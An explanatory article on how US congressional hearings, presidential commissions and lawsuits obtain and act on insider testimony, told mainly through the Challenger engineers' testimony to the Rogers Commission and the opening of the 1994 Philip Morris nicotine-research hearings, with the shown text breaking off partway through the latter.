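# Hearings, commissions and lawsuits that turned insiders' testimony into policy, from Challenger and tobacco to AI

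## How hearings, commissions and lawsuits obtain and use an insider's testimony

Insider testimony is evidence that current or former employees, contractors or board members give about a company or agency from first-hand knowledge of its work. In the United States, public authorities obtain it mainly through congressional oversight hearings, presidential commissions and lawsuits. In an oversight hearing, a committee of Congress questions witnesses about how an industry or agency behaves. A presidential commission is a temporary body that a president appoints to investigate an event and recommend action. Engineers who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger testified before one in 1986. Two former Philip Morris scientists described the company's nicotine research to a House subcommittee in 1994, and four years later lawsuits by the states ended in a national tobacco settlement.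 Since 2024, people who worked at AI companies have also brought warnings to Congress.

An insider who publicly contradicts the employer's account is a defector, whether or not they have resigned. Defectors can rarely change anything alone. Much depends on whether the body that hears them can force other people to answer, whether its procedures protect the witness, and what it can order afterwards.

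### Congressional committees

The Constitution does not mention a power to investigate, but the Supreme Court has inferred one from Congress's power to legislate, reasoning that Congress cannot write sensible laws without information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a committee may investigate any subject on which Congress could pass a law, even if it has no bill in mind, and courts will not examine its members' motives. That scope covers nearly everything a company does that affects the public. However, the Court has ruled that Congress may not expose private affairs merely for the sake of exposure or use its powers to try anyone for a crime.

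Committees get most of their information without compulsion. Staff telephone, write letters and ask for documents and briefings, and many people cooperate at least in part. When that fails, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In the House, most committee chairs can do this alone, usually after telling the ranking member, who leads the minority party's side of the committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, only two Senate chairs can act without the ranking member's consent: those of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and of its parent committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Everyone else in Congress can only seek voluntary cooperation and publicise the findings, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries*. If an insider's only ally is a member of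 the minority party, that member can therefore publicise the insider's account but cannot issue a subpoena.

Witnesses often testify under oath, and a single senator or two House members can be enough to take the testimony. Unlike parties to a trial, people who appear before a committee have no right to present their own evidence or cross-examine other witnesses, so a company cannot insist on questioning an engineer who contradicts it. Committees can also take depositions, which are sworn interviews outside the hearing room. In the House elected in 2024, every standing committee except Rules can order them, and staff lawyers may do the questioning with no member present. Staff use depositions to check an account and find out who has the facts before a public hearing.

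A witness who lies in a congressional investigation can be imprisoned for up to five years under the federal false-statements law, even if the witness was not under oath. Refusing to answer is harder to punish. The House or Senate can refer the witness for criminal contempt, a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the information. A committee can instead sue for a court order requiring the witness to comply. Both chambers once sent their own officers to arrest and hold witnesses, but neither appears to have done so since the 1930s.

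A witness may also invoke the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself, but a subpoenaed witness must appear and claim the right in response to specific questions. The federal appeals court in Washington reaffirmed this on 31 July 2026 in *de la Torre v. Cassidy* (Arnold & Porter, *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms That Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth*, 2026). By a two-thirds vote, the committee can then seek a court order that compels the testimony and stops prosecutors from using it against the witness. The order applies only to criminal charges, so it is no defence to an employer's claim for breach of contract.

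Once it has the testimony, a committee can publish it, draft a bill, press an agency to act, or pass evidence to prosecutors. It cannot fine a company, withdraw a product or order a redesign. Phil Barnett ran committee staff for Representative Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who led the tobacco hearings. He told *Oversight Matters* (2022), the Levin Center's podcast on legislative investigations, that a good hearing can change an administration's policy and occasionally public opinion. In his own example, Congress did not pass the tobacco statute until 15 years after the 1994 hearings.

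### Presidential commissions

A president can create a commission by executive order, choose its members and give it a deadline. Officials in the executive branch cooperate because the president has told them to. That instruction doesn't cover private companies and their employees, and a commission can subpoena them only if Congress passes a law allowing it. Congress granted that power to the commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In 2010 the House voted to do the same for the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but the Senate never passed the bill.

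A commission has time, expert staff and a single subject instead of coercive power. It can visit the plant, order its own tests and call a witness back when two accounts conflict. A committee that limits each member to five minutes of questions does these things poorly. The recommendations in a commission's report bind nobody until the president, an agency or Congress adopts them, so they carry more weight when the organisation at fault is a government agency that answers to the president than when it is a private firm.

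### Lawsuits

A lawsuit begins with a claim that somebody broke a legal duty to the plaintiff. Once a judge allows the claim to proceed, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question people under oath before trial, a stage called discovery. Lawyers can also subpoena outsiders, including former employees. The judge can penalise a party that withholds material, so lawyers often obtain memos and test results that no committee knew to ask for. At trial the other side cross-examines the insider, and testimony that withstands this is stronger than testimony given without cross-examination.

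Unlike Congress and commissions, courts can also award damages and order a defendant to stop what it is doing. Many cases settle first, though. A settlement can bind a company to terms that a judge might never have imposed, particularly when the plaintiff is a state attorney general suing on behalf of the public. It can also keep evidence from the public. Barnett recalled tobacco companies settling suits on condition that the documents stayed under seal.

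Companies contest the transfer of evidence between these bodies. On 18 December 1997 the House Commerce Committee published subpoenaed tobacco documents on the internet. Eight days later a state suing the manufacturers asked its court, in *Commonwealth v. Philip Morris Inc*, to reject the companies' claims of legal privilege over the same papers, since anyone could now read them. The companies replied that they had handed the papers over under compulsion and had waived nothing. Their argument about compulsion had some merit, because the recipient of a congressional subpoena generally cannot ask a court to cancel it in advance, and has to refuse to comply, risk contempt and raise the objection as a defence.

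### Secrecy agreements and the voluntary witness

Many insiders have signed a secrecy agreement, which bars them from disclosing company information. Some have also signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even if it is based on public facts. These are private contracts, and they do not excuse anyone from a legal duty to testify. According to Barnett, a subpoena will generally overcome a confidentiality agreement. Many agreements also include an exception for disclosures that the law requires.

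The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress considers itself bound by constitutional rights but free to accept or reject privileges that judges developed, including attorney-client privilege. If a committee can override attorney-client privilege, an employment contract is a weak reason to refuse to testify. There is some doubt about this power because the Supreme Court remarked in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that witnesses "have long been understood" to keep such privileges before Congress. That remark did not bind later courts, and the Research Service finds it unclear.

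A committee's invitation, unlike a subpoena, can be declined, so a company can argue that a former employee who accepts has chosen to break the agreement. Voluntary witnesses also give up procedural protections. Many people who speak to congressional investigators in private do so in a "transcribed interview". The rules for compelled depositions do not technically apply to these interviews, as the law firm Covington notes in *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025), but the penalties for lying do. For these reasons, some willing witnesses ask the committee for a "friendly" subpoena, which obliges them to testify.

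Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, published a memoir in March 2025. Meta, Facebook's parent company, filed for arbitration under the non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving. A day later the arbitrator temporarily ordered her to stop promoting the book and to make no critical comments about the company. Her lawyers wrote that the order prevented her from answering lawmakers in several countries, according to KRDO, a Colorado news station. She nonetheless accepted an invitation to testify before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook's Courtship of China*. On 9 April she told the senators that Meta had briefed China on American AI work and that its executives had lied to Congress, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta had dismissed her book as a mixture of old claims and false accusations.

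Five days after the hearing, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, wrote to Meta, citing her claim that the company was seeking $50,000 for each disparaging statement (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Grassley to Zuckerberg*, 2025). In July 2026 the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was still asking for Meta's legal bills and arbitration papers, to be delivered by 14 August, according to The Daily Signal's *Hawley Investigates Meta’s Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties* (2026). His letter says the company continued to pursue her in arbitration. These accounts come from a witness and her supporters in the Senate, and the letters cite no court ruling that endorses them. Still, they show that more than a year after the hearing, questions from senior senators of the majority party had not ended the dispute. A subpoena would have strengthened her defence for what she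 told the subcommittee but done little to protect her over the book, because it compels answers only to questions the committee has authority to ask.

Insiders report to regulators voluntarily, but federal law protects some of these reports from secrecy agreements. A 2011 Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the commission's staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Neither provision covers reports that don't involve a suspected violation of law.

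### Illegal conduct and lawful danger

Most American whistleblower law has the same condition. It forbids employers to punish people for making certain reports, called protected disclosures, and for employees of private companies the statutes mostly define these by the rule the employer may have broken. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for instance, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or certain related frauds, including to Congress. An engineer who warns that a legal practice may kill people usually has no comparable statute to rely on.

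Some laws are exceptions. Federal civil servants may disclose "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" without pointing to a violation, and railway workers are protected when they report hazardous conditions. But there are reasons the laws generally require a suspected violation. Legislators wrote many of them to bring tips to agencies that enforce particular rules, and a judge can compare an employee's belief with the text of a rule. Danger is a matter of degree, and competent engineers disagree about it. Employers fear that a broad standard would protect every employee who lost a technical argument.

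That rationale works worst for new products, when insiders know the hazard but legislators have not yet written a rule against it. It can also fail for old ones. Barnett described tobacco in 1994 as killing over 400,000 people a year while "virtually unregulated", so a scientist who revealed that nicotine was addictive would not, by that fact alone, have reported a crime. Several recent bills on AI whistleblowers try to extend protection to people who report dangers that break no law.

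Congress is well suited to hearing about dangers that break no law, because its authority to investigate rests on the possibility that the law should change. Courts can sometimes address these dangers too, since a person injured by a product that meets every regulation may still have a claim for negligence or failure to warn. A private employee who warns of such a danger often has less legal protection than one who reports fraud.

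### Four questions and an example

Four questions help in comparing the cases, since witnesses of equal courage have had very different results:

- Who could compel testimony?
- What freed the witness to speak?
- What did the testimony add to other evidence?
- Who had the power to act on it?

A policy effect is a binding change (a rule, statute, settlement, redesign or new office) that can be traced in part to the testimony. Headlines do not count, nor do promises that a company can withdraw. The link need only be partial, because an insider is seldom the only cause of a new law.

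A hypothetical engineer works at a private firm that sells warehouse-sized batteries to electricity companies. In her tests, 3 of 40 units catch fire after repeated fast charging in hot weather. Her managers think the test conditions are unrealistic and ship the batteries. No regulation covers this kind of failure, and the firm has made no false statement about it. She resigns and signs a secrecy agreement in return for severance pay.

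She writes first to a senator in the minority party, who is alarmed and can invite her to a meeting but cannot subpoena her or the firm. A House committee chair can subpoena both. The chair's subpoena legally requires her to answer despite the agreement, and she describes the tests under oath. That evening she declines a newspaper interview because the subpoena does not cover it.

The committee already knew of four fires, which the firm blamed on careless installation. She testifies that the firm had seen the same failure in its own laboratory before the first sale, and she names the file that holds the results. The committee subpoenas the file. If she had offered only her opinion that the batteries were unsafe, the firm could have produced another engineer who disagreed, and the members would have had little basis for choosing between them.

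The committee cannot recall the batteries, but it publishes the file and drafts a bill for a fire standard. The bill stalls. Meanwhile, a state attorney general reads the file and sues the firm for failing to warn its customers. The firm settles, agreeing to redesign the cooling system and pay for replacements. That settlement is a policy effect that can be traced in part to her testimony, through the published file. Otherwise, the attorney general might have found the file only in discovery, if he had thought to sue at all.

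## The Rogers Commission and the Challenger engineers, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The following Monday President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission to investigate. Its chairman was William Rogers, a former secretary of state, and its members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride, the physicist Richard Feynman and the Air Force general Donald Kutyna. Reagan gave them 120 days to establish the probable cause and recommend corrections. He could instruct NASA to cooperate, but not a private contractor.

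Transcripts of the hearings take up two of the five volumes of the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). At the commission's first session, on 6 February, the chairman said that it would rely "in large part" on NASA's own investigations. Eight days later he swore in nine employees of Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster motors, to find out why the company had first advised against the launch and then approved it. The commission knew about the advice because one of the nine, Allan McDonald, had volunteered this information.

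### How the booster joint sealed

Two solid-fuel boosters provided most of the shuttle's thrust at liftoff. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the booster work. Thiokol made the motors in Utah in steel segments, which crews at Kennedy Space Center in Florida stacked and joined. These field joints were about 12 feet across. A lip on one segment fitted into a slot on the next, and 180 steel pins held them together. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, ran round the joint to keep in the hot gas.

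Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, told the commission that at ignition, gas breaks through a layer of putty and pushes the first, or primary, O-ring across its groove and into the narrow gap between the steel surfaces, sealing it. The same pressure bends the joint and widens the gap. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases at Thiokol, said that the company's early analysis had predicted no widening. Tests with pressurised water showed that the gap did widen, and later measurements put the increase at about 0.042 inches. Thiokol had included a secondary O-ring to stop gas that got past the primary, but that ring had to fill the same widening gap.

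The joint's seal depended on the first fraction of a second after ignition. For about 170 milliseconds the gap had barely opened, and either ring could seal it. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds, Thiokol's engineers did not think the secondary ring was likely to. If the primary ring was slow to seat, hot gas would get past it and could burn away the rubber before the ring sealed the gap. By then the secondary ring might no longer work as a backup. Engineers called the gas leak blow-by and the damage to the ring erosion.

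Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had worked on the seals for five and a half years, told the commission that using a cold O-ring was like trying to shove a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

NASA already knew that the joint was weak. In December 1982 it had reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, its label for a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Mulloy said the agency had accepted the risk partly because the Titan rocket had flown about 70 times with a similar joint and only one O-ring. Commission member Robert Hotz pointed out that Titan's joint was the other way up. In the summer of 1985, after gas had reached a secondary O-ring in a nozzle joint, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row.

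The evidence about temperature was thinner, and two flights mattered most. Several days of cold before a January 1985 launch had cooled the O-rings to an estimated 53°F (12°C), the lowest of any flight until then. When Boisjoly inspected the recovered boosters, he found jet-black soot in the grease between the rings, across 80 degrees of one joint's circumference and 110 degrees of another's. The second flight, in October 1985, launched with the joints at 75°F and also had soot behind a primary ring. There was less soot and it was greyer, but finding any at that temperature made the link with cold much harder to prove.

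### The teleconference on the eve of launch

NASA cancelled a launch attempt on 27 January because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall well below freezing overnight. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, called a meeting of engineers, who were alarmed. He then telephoned McDonald, the director of the motor project and the company's senior representative at Kennedy. McDonald got him the detailed forecast and told him to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering. McDonald wanted the company to name the lowest acceptable launch temperature, and wanted engineers to choose it.

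The main call began at 8:45 that evening. The commission later listed 34 participants at Thiokol's plant, Marshall and Kennedy. Boisjoly presented the soot from the January 1985 flight and argued that cold would delay the primary ring from sealing until the secondary ring could no longer help. Someone brought up the October flight. When others asked him to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold O-rings spring back, but had run into problems with the test equipment. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation to launch only if the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. The company estimated that they would be at 29°F (−2°C) the next morning.

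George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said that he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy then asked Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of boosters, who said that he could not recommend a launch. Mulloy replied that nothing in the data changed NASA's reasoning for flying. He also reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, a remark that newspapers often quoted afterwards. Mulloy told the commission that he might have used some of those words. He said he meant that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule.

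Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, but the Utah group stayed off the line for half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, began by saying that they needed to make a management decision. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot. Neither persuaded the managers, and both sat down. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to the launch. They reasoned that the O-rings could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed.

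When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had not changed his mind, but he told the commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it.

McDonald, at Kennedy, kept arguing. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had let the motor fly outside the conditions it was qualified for. Kilminster signed the recommendation and faxed it from Utah. Towards midnight Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Johnson Space Center in Houston, to discuss the weather in the booster recovery area. Neither mentioned Thiokol's objections.

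### How the commission found out

The commission learned of the dispute at a closed session on 10 February. The New York Times had just published internal NASA memos about O-ring erosion, and Rogers wanted an explanation. According to the commission's transcript, Mulloy described the joint at length before William Lucas, the director of Marshall, reminded him that he had also talked to Thiokol shortly before the launch. Mulloy said Thiokol had wanted to point out that the O-rings would be colder than on any earlier flight. After the discussion, he said, "we all concluded that there was no problem", and Thiokol had confirmed this in writing.

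Ride asked whether NASA had any memos about launching with cold O-rings, and Mulloy said he did not know of any at Marshall. The conversation moved on to ice, leak checks and the next day's schedule. Then Mulloy told Rogers that McDonald wanted to make a point.

McDonald said that Thiokol had called the meeting itself and had recommended against launching below 53°F. Kutyna asked what the temperature had been, and Mulloy answered that the prediction was 29°F. Rogers wasn't sure that everyone had understood McDonald, so he asked him to stand up and repeat himself more loudly. He then asked whether Thiokol had recommended against the launch and never changed its mind. McDonald said that it had changed its mind after NASA found the data inconclusive, and he conceded that much of the data was. Feynman made McDonald go through the numbers until the contradiction between them was plain.

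Mulloy had accurately reported the call, the 53-degree figure and the final recommendation, but he had left out the advice that came in between. A commission member who heard only his version would have thought that Thiokol had raised a question and NASA had answered it. McDonald had copies of the charts Thiokol had faxed that night, so the commission could check his account.

### Sworn testimony at Kennedy

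The commission met at Kennedy four days later. Rogers first told the witnesses that the session was informal and they need not take an oath, since he only wanted to establish the facts. A few minutes later he changed his mind, because the commission had sworn in everyone else and an exception might "look a little odd". He had nine Thiokol employees stand together to take the oath. When a member asked whether NASA recorded its teleconferences, Mulloy said it did not, and Rogers asked for everybody's notes.

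The managers testified first. Boisjoly followed, with notes he had written the day before and copies of his earlier reports. "I can't quantify it", he said of the effect of cold, but it was "away from the direction of goodness". He agreed with the astronaut Robert Crippen that the meeting had reversed NASA's usual practice. Contractors normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but he felt that Thiokol had to show that night that it was not.

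Thompson told the commission that after 100 to 125 milliseconds the joint had no working secondary O-ring. This contradicted the reasoning in Kilminster's fax. Joseph Sutter, an aircraft engineer on the commission, said he had listened for two hours without learning whether anybody had thought the second seal worked. Rogers asked Thompson whether other engineers had taken the opposite view. Thompson said he had about 25 people working for him and knew of none who would have. Mason objected that most of them had not known there was an issue that night, so their opinions were conjecture.

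Mason argued in his defence that 53°F had never been a limit, that nobody would have refused to fly at 50, and that every new flight had gone somewhat beyond experience. Ride replied that the time to go through frontiers was "during testing, not during the flights". Another member, the physicist Arthur Walker, thought that 25 degrees was a large step to take at once. Mason also argued that one bad joint in the cold, on a flight where others had sealed, was weak statistical evidence. He was right, but weak evidence of danger did not show that the joint was safe, and Thiokol had tested it very little in the cold.

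Rogers was about to move to the next agenda item when McDonald asked to testify, since he had caused the meeting. He described Mulloy's complaint about new launch rules and his own argument over the motor's qualified temperature range. Reinartz had told him that the motor was qualified from 40 to 90°F, and McDonald had asked why, in that case, NASA had accepted a recommendation to fly at 29°F. Mulloy had answered that the 40-degree limit applied to the propellant's average temperature. McDonald thought this absurd, because the propellant insulated so well that its average temperature would hardly change even if the motor sat for hours at 100 below zero.

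### The public hearings

NASA and Thiokol had until the evening of Friday 21 February to hand over personal notes and memoranda about the call, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Trying to Reconstruct Launching Dispute*. The commission held a public hearing the following Tuesday in a State Department auditorium. It had given every witness a written chronology to correct. Rogers promised an early reply to anyone who felt unfairly accused, and cautioned that the joint might not be the cause.

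McDonald testified first, again under oath. Rogers asked him to tell the whole story from the first telephone call, and said that the members would try not to interrupt. Mason testified next, at the company's request, and then Boisjoly and Thompson. That evening, The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour reported McDonald's testimony that he had been sure NASA's top officials would hear of his opposition.

Feynman told Boisjoly that he had been trying to prove the seal would fail, which he could not have done because five of Challenger's six field joints did not fail. Boisjoly could show that the joint was outside the conditions anyone had tested, but the managers had not accepted this as a reason to delay the launch.

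Lund, who had voted for the launch, gave the testimony that did the most damage to NASA that day. Rogers asked him why he had changed his mind when he changed hats. Lund said that Thiokol had always had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the company could not prove absolutely that the motor would fail. He had noticed only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

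At the Rogers Commission's hearing on 26 February, Mulloy complained that the previous day's testimony, and newspaper coverage of it, gave a misleading picture. He denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, since Kilminster had asked for the break himself. He and Hardy also recalled that just before the break, McDonald had urged Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary ring was in position to seal. This does not fit McDonald's account well. Hardy had taken the remark as an argument for launching. McDonald may have meant only that his colleagues should examine the claim, but Hardy's reading was a natural one for someone listening by telephone.

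### From testimony to finding

The Rogers Commission devoted a chapter of its report, "The Contributing Cause of The Accident", to the launch decision, which it called flawed. It said that those who made the decision did not know about the recent history of O-ring problems, Thiokol's first written recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition after their managers gave way. If they had known all the facts, the commission wrote, it was "highly unlikely" that they would have launched that day.

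The decision-makers the commission meant were Aldrich and his superior at NASA headquarters, Jesse Moore. Rogers asked both of them, as well as the launch director and the head of Kennedy, whether they had known that Thiokol objected, and all four said no. NASA ranked its shuttle managers in levels, and Mulloy and Reinartz, at Level III, were supposed to pass critical problems up to Aldrich. Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, had advised him early that evening to warn Aldrich, but Reinartz admitted he had decided against it. Mulloy said he had considered the matter a resolved Level III issue, and still did.

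From this the commission concluded that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. It also found that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "at the urging of Marshall" to accommodate a major customer. Marshall's urging is well supported, because Lund, a Thiokol manager, confirmed that Mulloy and Hardy had made the company think again, but the motive is an inference. Mason told the commission's staff that Mulloy and Hardy's comments had made little difference to him and had probably affected the engineers more.

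The claim that better-informed officials would have been highly unlikely to launch rests on what they said after seven people had died. Lucas's testimony weakens it. He said he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight, but he also admitted being told on the morning of the launch that some of them had recommended waiting for 53°F. He had seen Kilminster's signed fax and let the matter rest. Aldrich might have done the same if he had been told, though he could at least have telephoned Thiokol to ask.

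Rockwell International, which built the shuttle's orbiter, also warned NASA before the launch, but the commission found its recommendation ambiguous. Rockwell was worried that ice on the launch tower might damage the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles. Its president for shuttle work, Rocco Petrone, had decided from California that it was unsafe to launch. His representative in Florida, Robert Glaysher, told Aldrich's meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's people took this for ordinary caution. The commission criticised NASA for launching anyway, and determined that ice had not caused the accident. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had written down a number and a clear recommendation, which made it much harder to argue later about what they had meant.

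### What the engineers added to the other evidence

The physical evidence would have been enough for the commission to determine why the shuttle was destroyed, even if none of Thiokol's engineers had testified. Film of the launch showed a puff of dark smoke at the lower field joint of the right-hand booster less than a second after ignition, and later a flame in the same place. Salvage crews recovered parts of the booster from the sea with a hole burned through the joint. Laboratory tests showed how slowly a cold O-ring recovers its shape, and on 11 February Feynman demonstrated this in public with a clamp and a glass of iced water. The commission concluded that the joint had failed because of a faulty design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature.

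The commission learned most of the joint's history from documents, including the 1982 reclassification and the six waivers. It searched what it described as several inches of readiness paperwork for this flight and found no mention of the O-rings. When Mulloy testified in May that he had told everyone about the O-ring problem and that the readiness reviews would confirm this, the commission checked the reviews and reported that they did not.

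For the events of 27 January, however, NASA had no recording, and the only signed document was a recommendation to launch. A thorough investigator would probably have found Thiokol's earlier charts, since there were copies in Alabama and Florida as well as Utah. But the charts could not have shown why Thiokol changed its recommendation during a half-hour conversation in a closed room. Only the people in that room knew about Thompson's sketch, the photographs and the remark about the hats. The engineers testified about these, and Lund and Mason confirmed the outline of their account under oath.

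Boisjoly's testimony was more persuasive because he had put his fears in writing before the accident. In a memo to Lund dated 31 July 1985, which he later gave the commission, he warned that failure of the joint could cost lives.

### Recommendations, redesign and return to flight

The commission delivered its report in June 1986 with nine recommendations. They covered:

- a new or redesigned booster joint, with independent experts reviewing the work;
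- a stronger shuttle programme manager, with astronauts in management posts and a safety panel;
- a fresh review of every part whose failure could destroy the shuttle;
- a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator;
- better communication, including an end to Marshall's isolation;
- safer landings;
- ways for a crew to escape;
- a flight rate that matched NASA's resources;
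- stricter control of maintenance and spare parts.

Of the commission's recommendations, the one on communication was influenced most by the engineers. In it, the commission asked NASA to set rules for imposing and lifting launch constraints, and to record its readiness reviews and pre-launch management meetings.

The commission's recommendations did not bind NASA until 13 June, when President Reagan directed its administrator, James Fletcher, to carry them out as soon as possible and to report within 30 days on how he would do so. By the time Fletcher replied in mid-July, he had created an Office of Safety, Reliability and Quality Assurance at headquarters, under an associate administrator who reported to him.

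Thiokol and Marshall redesigned the joint while a panel of the independent National Research Council reviewed their work. They added a third O-ring and a metal lip that gripped the inner wall of the joint and limited its opening. Rubber insulation shaped to press against itself replaced the putty, and electric heaters kept the joint warm. Some of these ideas predated the accident. Mulloy had told the commission on 10 February that a lighter motor then under development had a similar lip, which could also be fitted to the steel motor. Aldrich testified that Marshall had begun buying motor casings in 1985 to test new joint designs. NASA would therefore have improved the joint eventually, and after the accident it would have done so without any testimony. The engineers' evidence bears more on NASA's management changes, where the commission relied on their account of how the warning had got no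 further than Marshall.

The shuttle flew again on 29 September 1988, 32 months after the accident, when Discovery carried five astronauts into orbit and back.

Congress had meanwhile made its own inquiries. The Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space's *Space Shuttle Accident* (1986) records three days of hearings, one in February and two in June. The House Committee on Science and Technology held a longer series that summer. It questioned Thiokol's chairman, Charles Locke, at a session that McDonald, Boisjoly and Thompson also attended.

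In its report that October, the House committee agreed with the commission about the joint but not about the decision to launch. It thought the underlying problem was poor technical judgment over several years by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, who had known enough about the seals to act, and that better communication would not have fixed this. The committee also blamed pressure from a flight schedule that NASA could not meet.

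The committee had a strong case, since Mulloy and Hardy heard everything the engineers had to say on 27 January and still favoured the launch. If the committee was right, Boisjoly's warning needed both the better route to the top that the commission called for and somebody there who would treat a lack of test data as a reason to stop.

### What happened to the witnesses

McDonald and Boisjoly were still Thiokol employees when they testified. By the Rogers Commission's closed session on 2 May, the company had moved both men to jobs in which they no longer dealt directly with NASA. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs* reported that investigators asked whether the company was punishing the two men for their part in the inquiry. McDonald said he had not lost his rank. "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job", he told them.

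The commission embarrassed the company by making this testimony public, but it had no power to order a reinstatement. Members of Congress had more leverage, and introduced a resolution that threatened Thiokol's future NASA contracts over its treatment of the engineers. Thiokol gave in, made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. He stayed with the company until he retired in 2001, and later wrote a book about the accident.

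Boisjoly fared much worse. Colleagues shunned him, and in the summer of 1986 he went on sick leave with symptoms of post-traumatic stress. He never returned to his job. He sued Thiokol, partly under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue contractors for defrauding the government, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 1988. That year the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He spent much of the rest of his life lecturing on engineering ethics and died in 2012.

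Congress could threaten Thiokol's contracts on behalf of both men, and that protected the one who could keep working there. Congress could do much less for the other, whose health and working relationships had broken down, and the courts did nothing for him. The quality of their evidence had little to do with the difference.

### Columbia and the safety office

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and its seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch and opened a hole in its heat shield. Engineers saw the impact on film the day after launch and repeatedly asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain any.

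The board that investigated the 2003 Columbia accident compared it at length with Challenger. It found that managers had come to see foam strikes as routine, as they had O-ring erosion, because earlier flights had survived them. It also found that engineers were again required to prove that something was unsafe, although NASA's rules called for proof that it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal to the Rogers Commission 17 years earlier.

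The board judged that NASA's safety office did not meet the Rogers Commission's intent. NASA had created the office within weeks of the commission's report, with the title and reporting line the commission had asked for. But its head had no direct authority over safety staff across the agency, and those staff still got their funding from the programmes and centres they checked. The board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority with its own funding, responsible for approving any departure from technical requirements, and give the headquarters safety office direct control over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

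## The Waxman hearings and the release of two Philip Morris scientists, 1994

Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele testified about experiments that had ended ten years earlier, whereas the Thiokol engineers had testified about a meeting only a few weeks after it took place. DeNoble and Mele had worked for Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, and had signed secrecy agreements that barred them from discussing the research. Unlike the engineers, they had no recent accident to make their evidence urgent and no presidential inquiry to hear it. They were able to speak because a House subcommittee learned of the experiments and one of its members asked Philip Morris, in front of television cameras, to let them talk.

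### The nicotine laboratory in Richmond

DeNoble was a psychologist who studied how drugs affect behaviour. His *Written Direct*, a sworn statement for a later federal case against the industry, describes a telephone call in which William Dunn of Philip Morris invited him to set up a laboratory to support the company's nicotine analogue programme. Philip Morris hoped to find a molecule similar to nicotine that would act on smokers' brains in the same way but do less harm to their hearts. Salon's *Civil warrior* (2000) describes the explicit purpose of DeNoble's work as a safer cigarette. He joined the research centre in Richmond, Virginia, in 1980, and Mele worked with him there.

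The two men first had to measure nicotine's own effects so that they could judge a substitute. They used intravenous self-administration, a standard method for testing drugs. A researcher runs a thin tube into a rat's vein and puts the rat in a cage with a lever. Each time the rat presses the lever, a pump injects a small dose. Phil Barnett, the Waxman aide, told the Levin Center that rats rarely pressed the lever for salt water but pressed it repeatedly for nicotine. The doses were similar to those a smoker gets from a cigarette.

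Psychologists call a drug a reinforcer if an animal will repeat whatever action produced it. They can measure the strength of the effect by requiring more lever presses for each dose until the animal gives up. Rats aren't influenced by cigarette advertisements or friends who smoke, and the nicotine goes straight into their blood, so they aren't pressing for the taste. If a rat keeps working for more, the chemical itself must be rewarding. Rats will do the same for heroin and cocaine, which is why pharmacologists treat the behaviour as a warning that people could become addicted.

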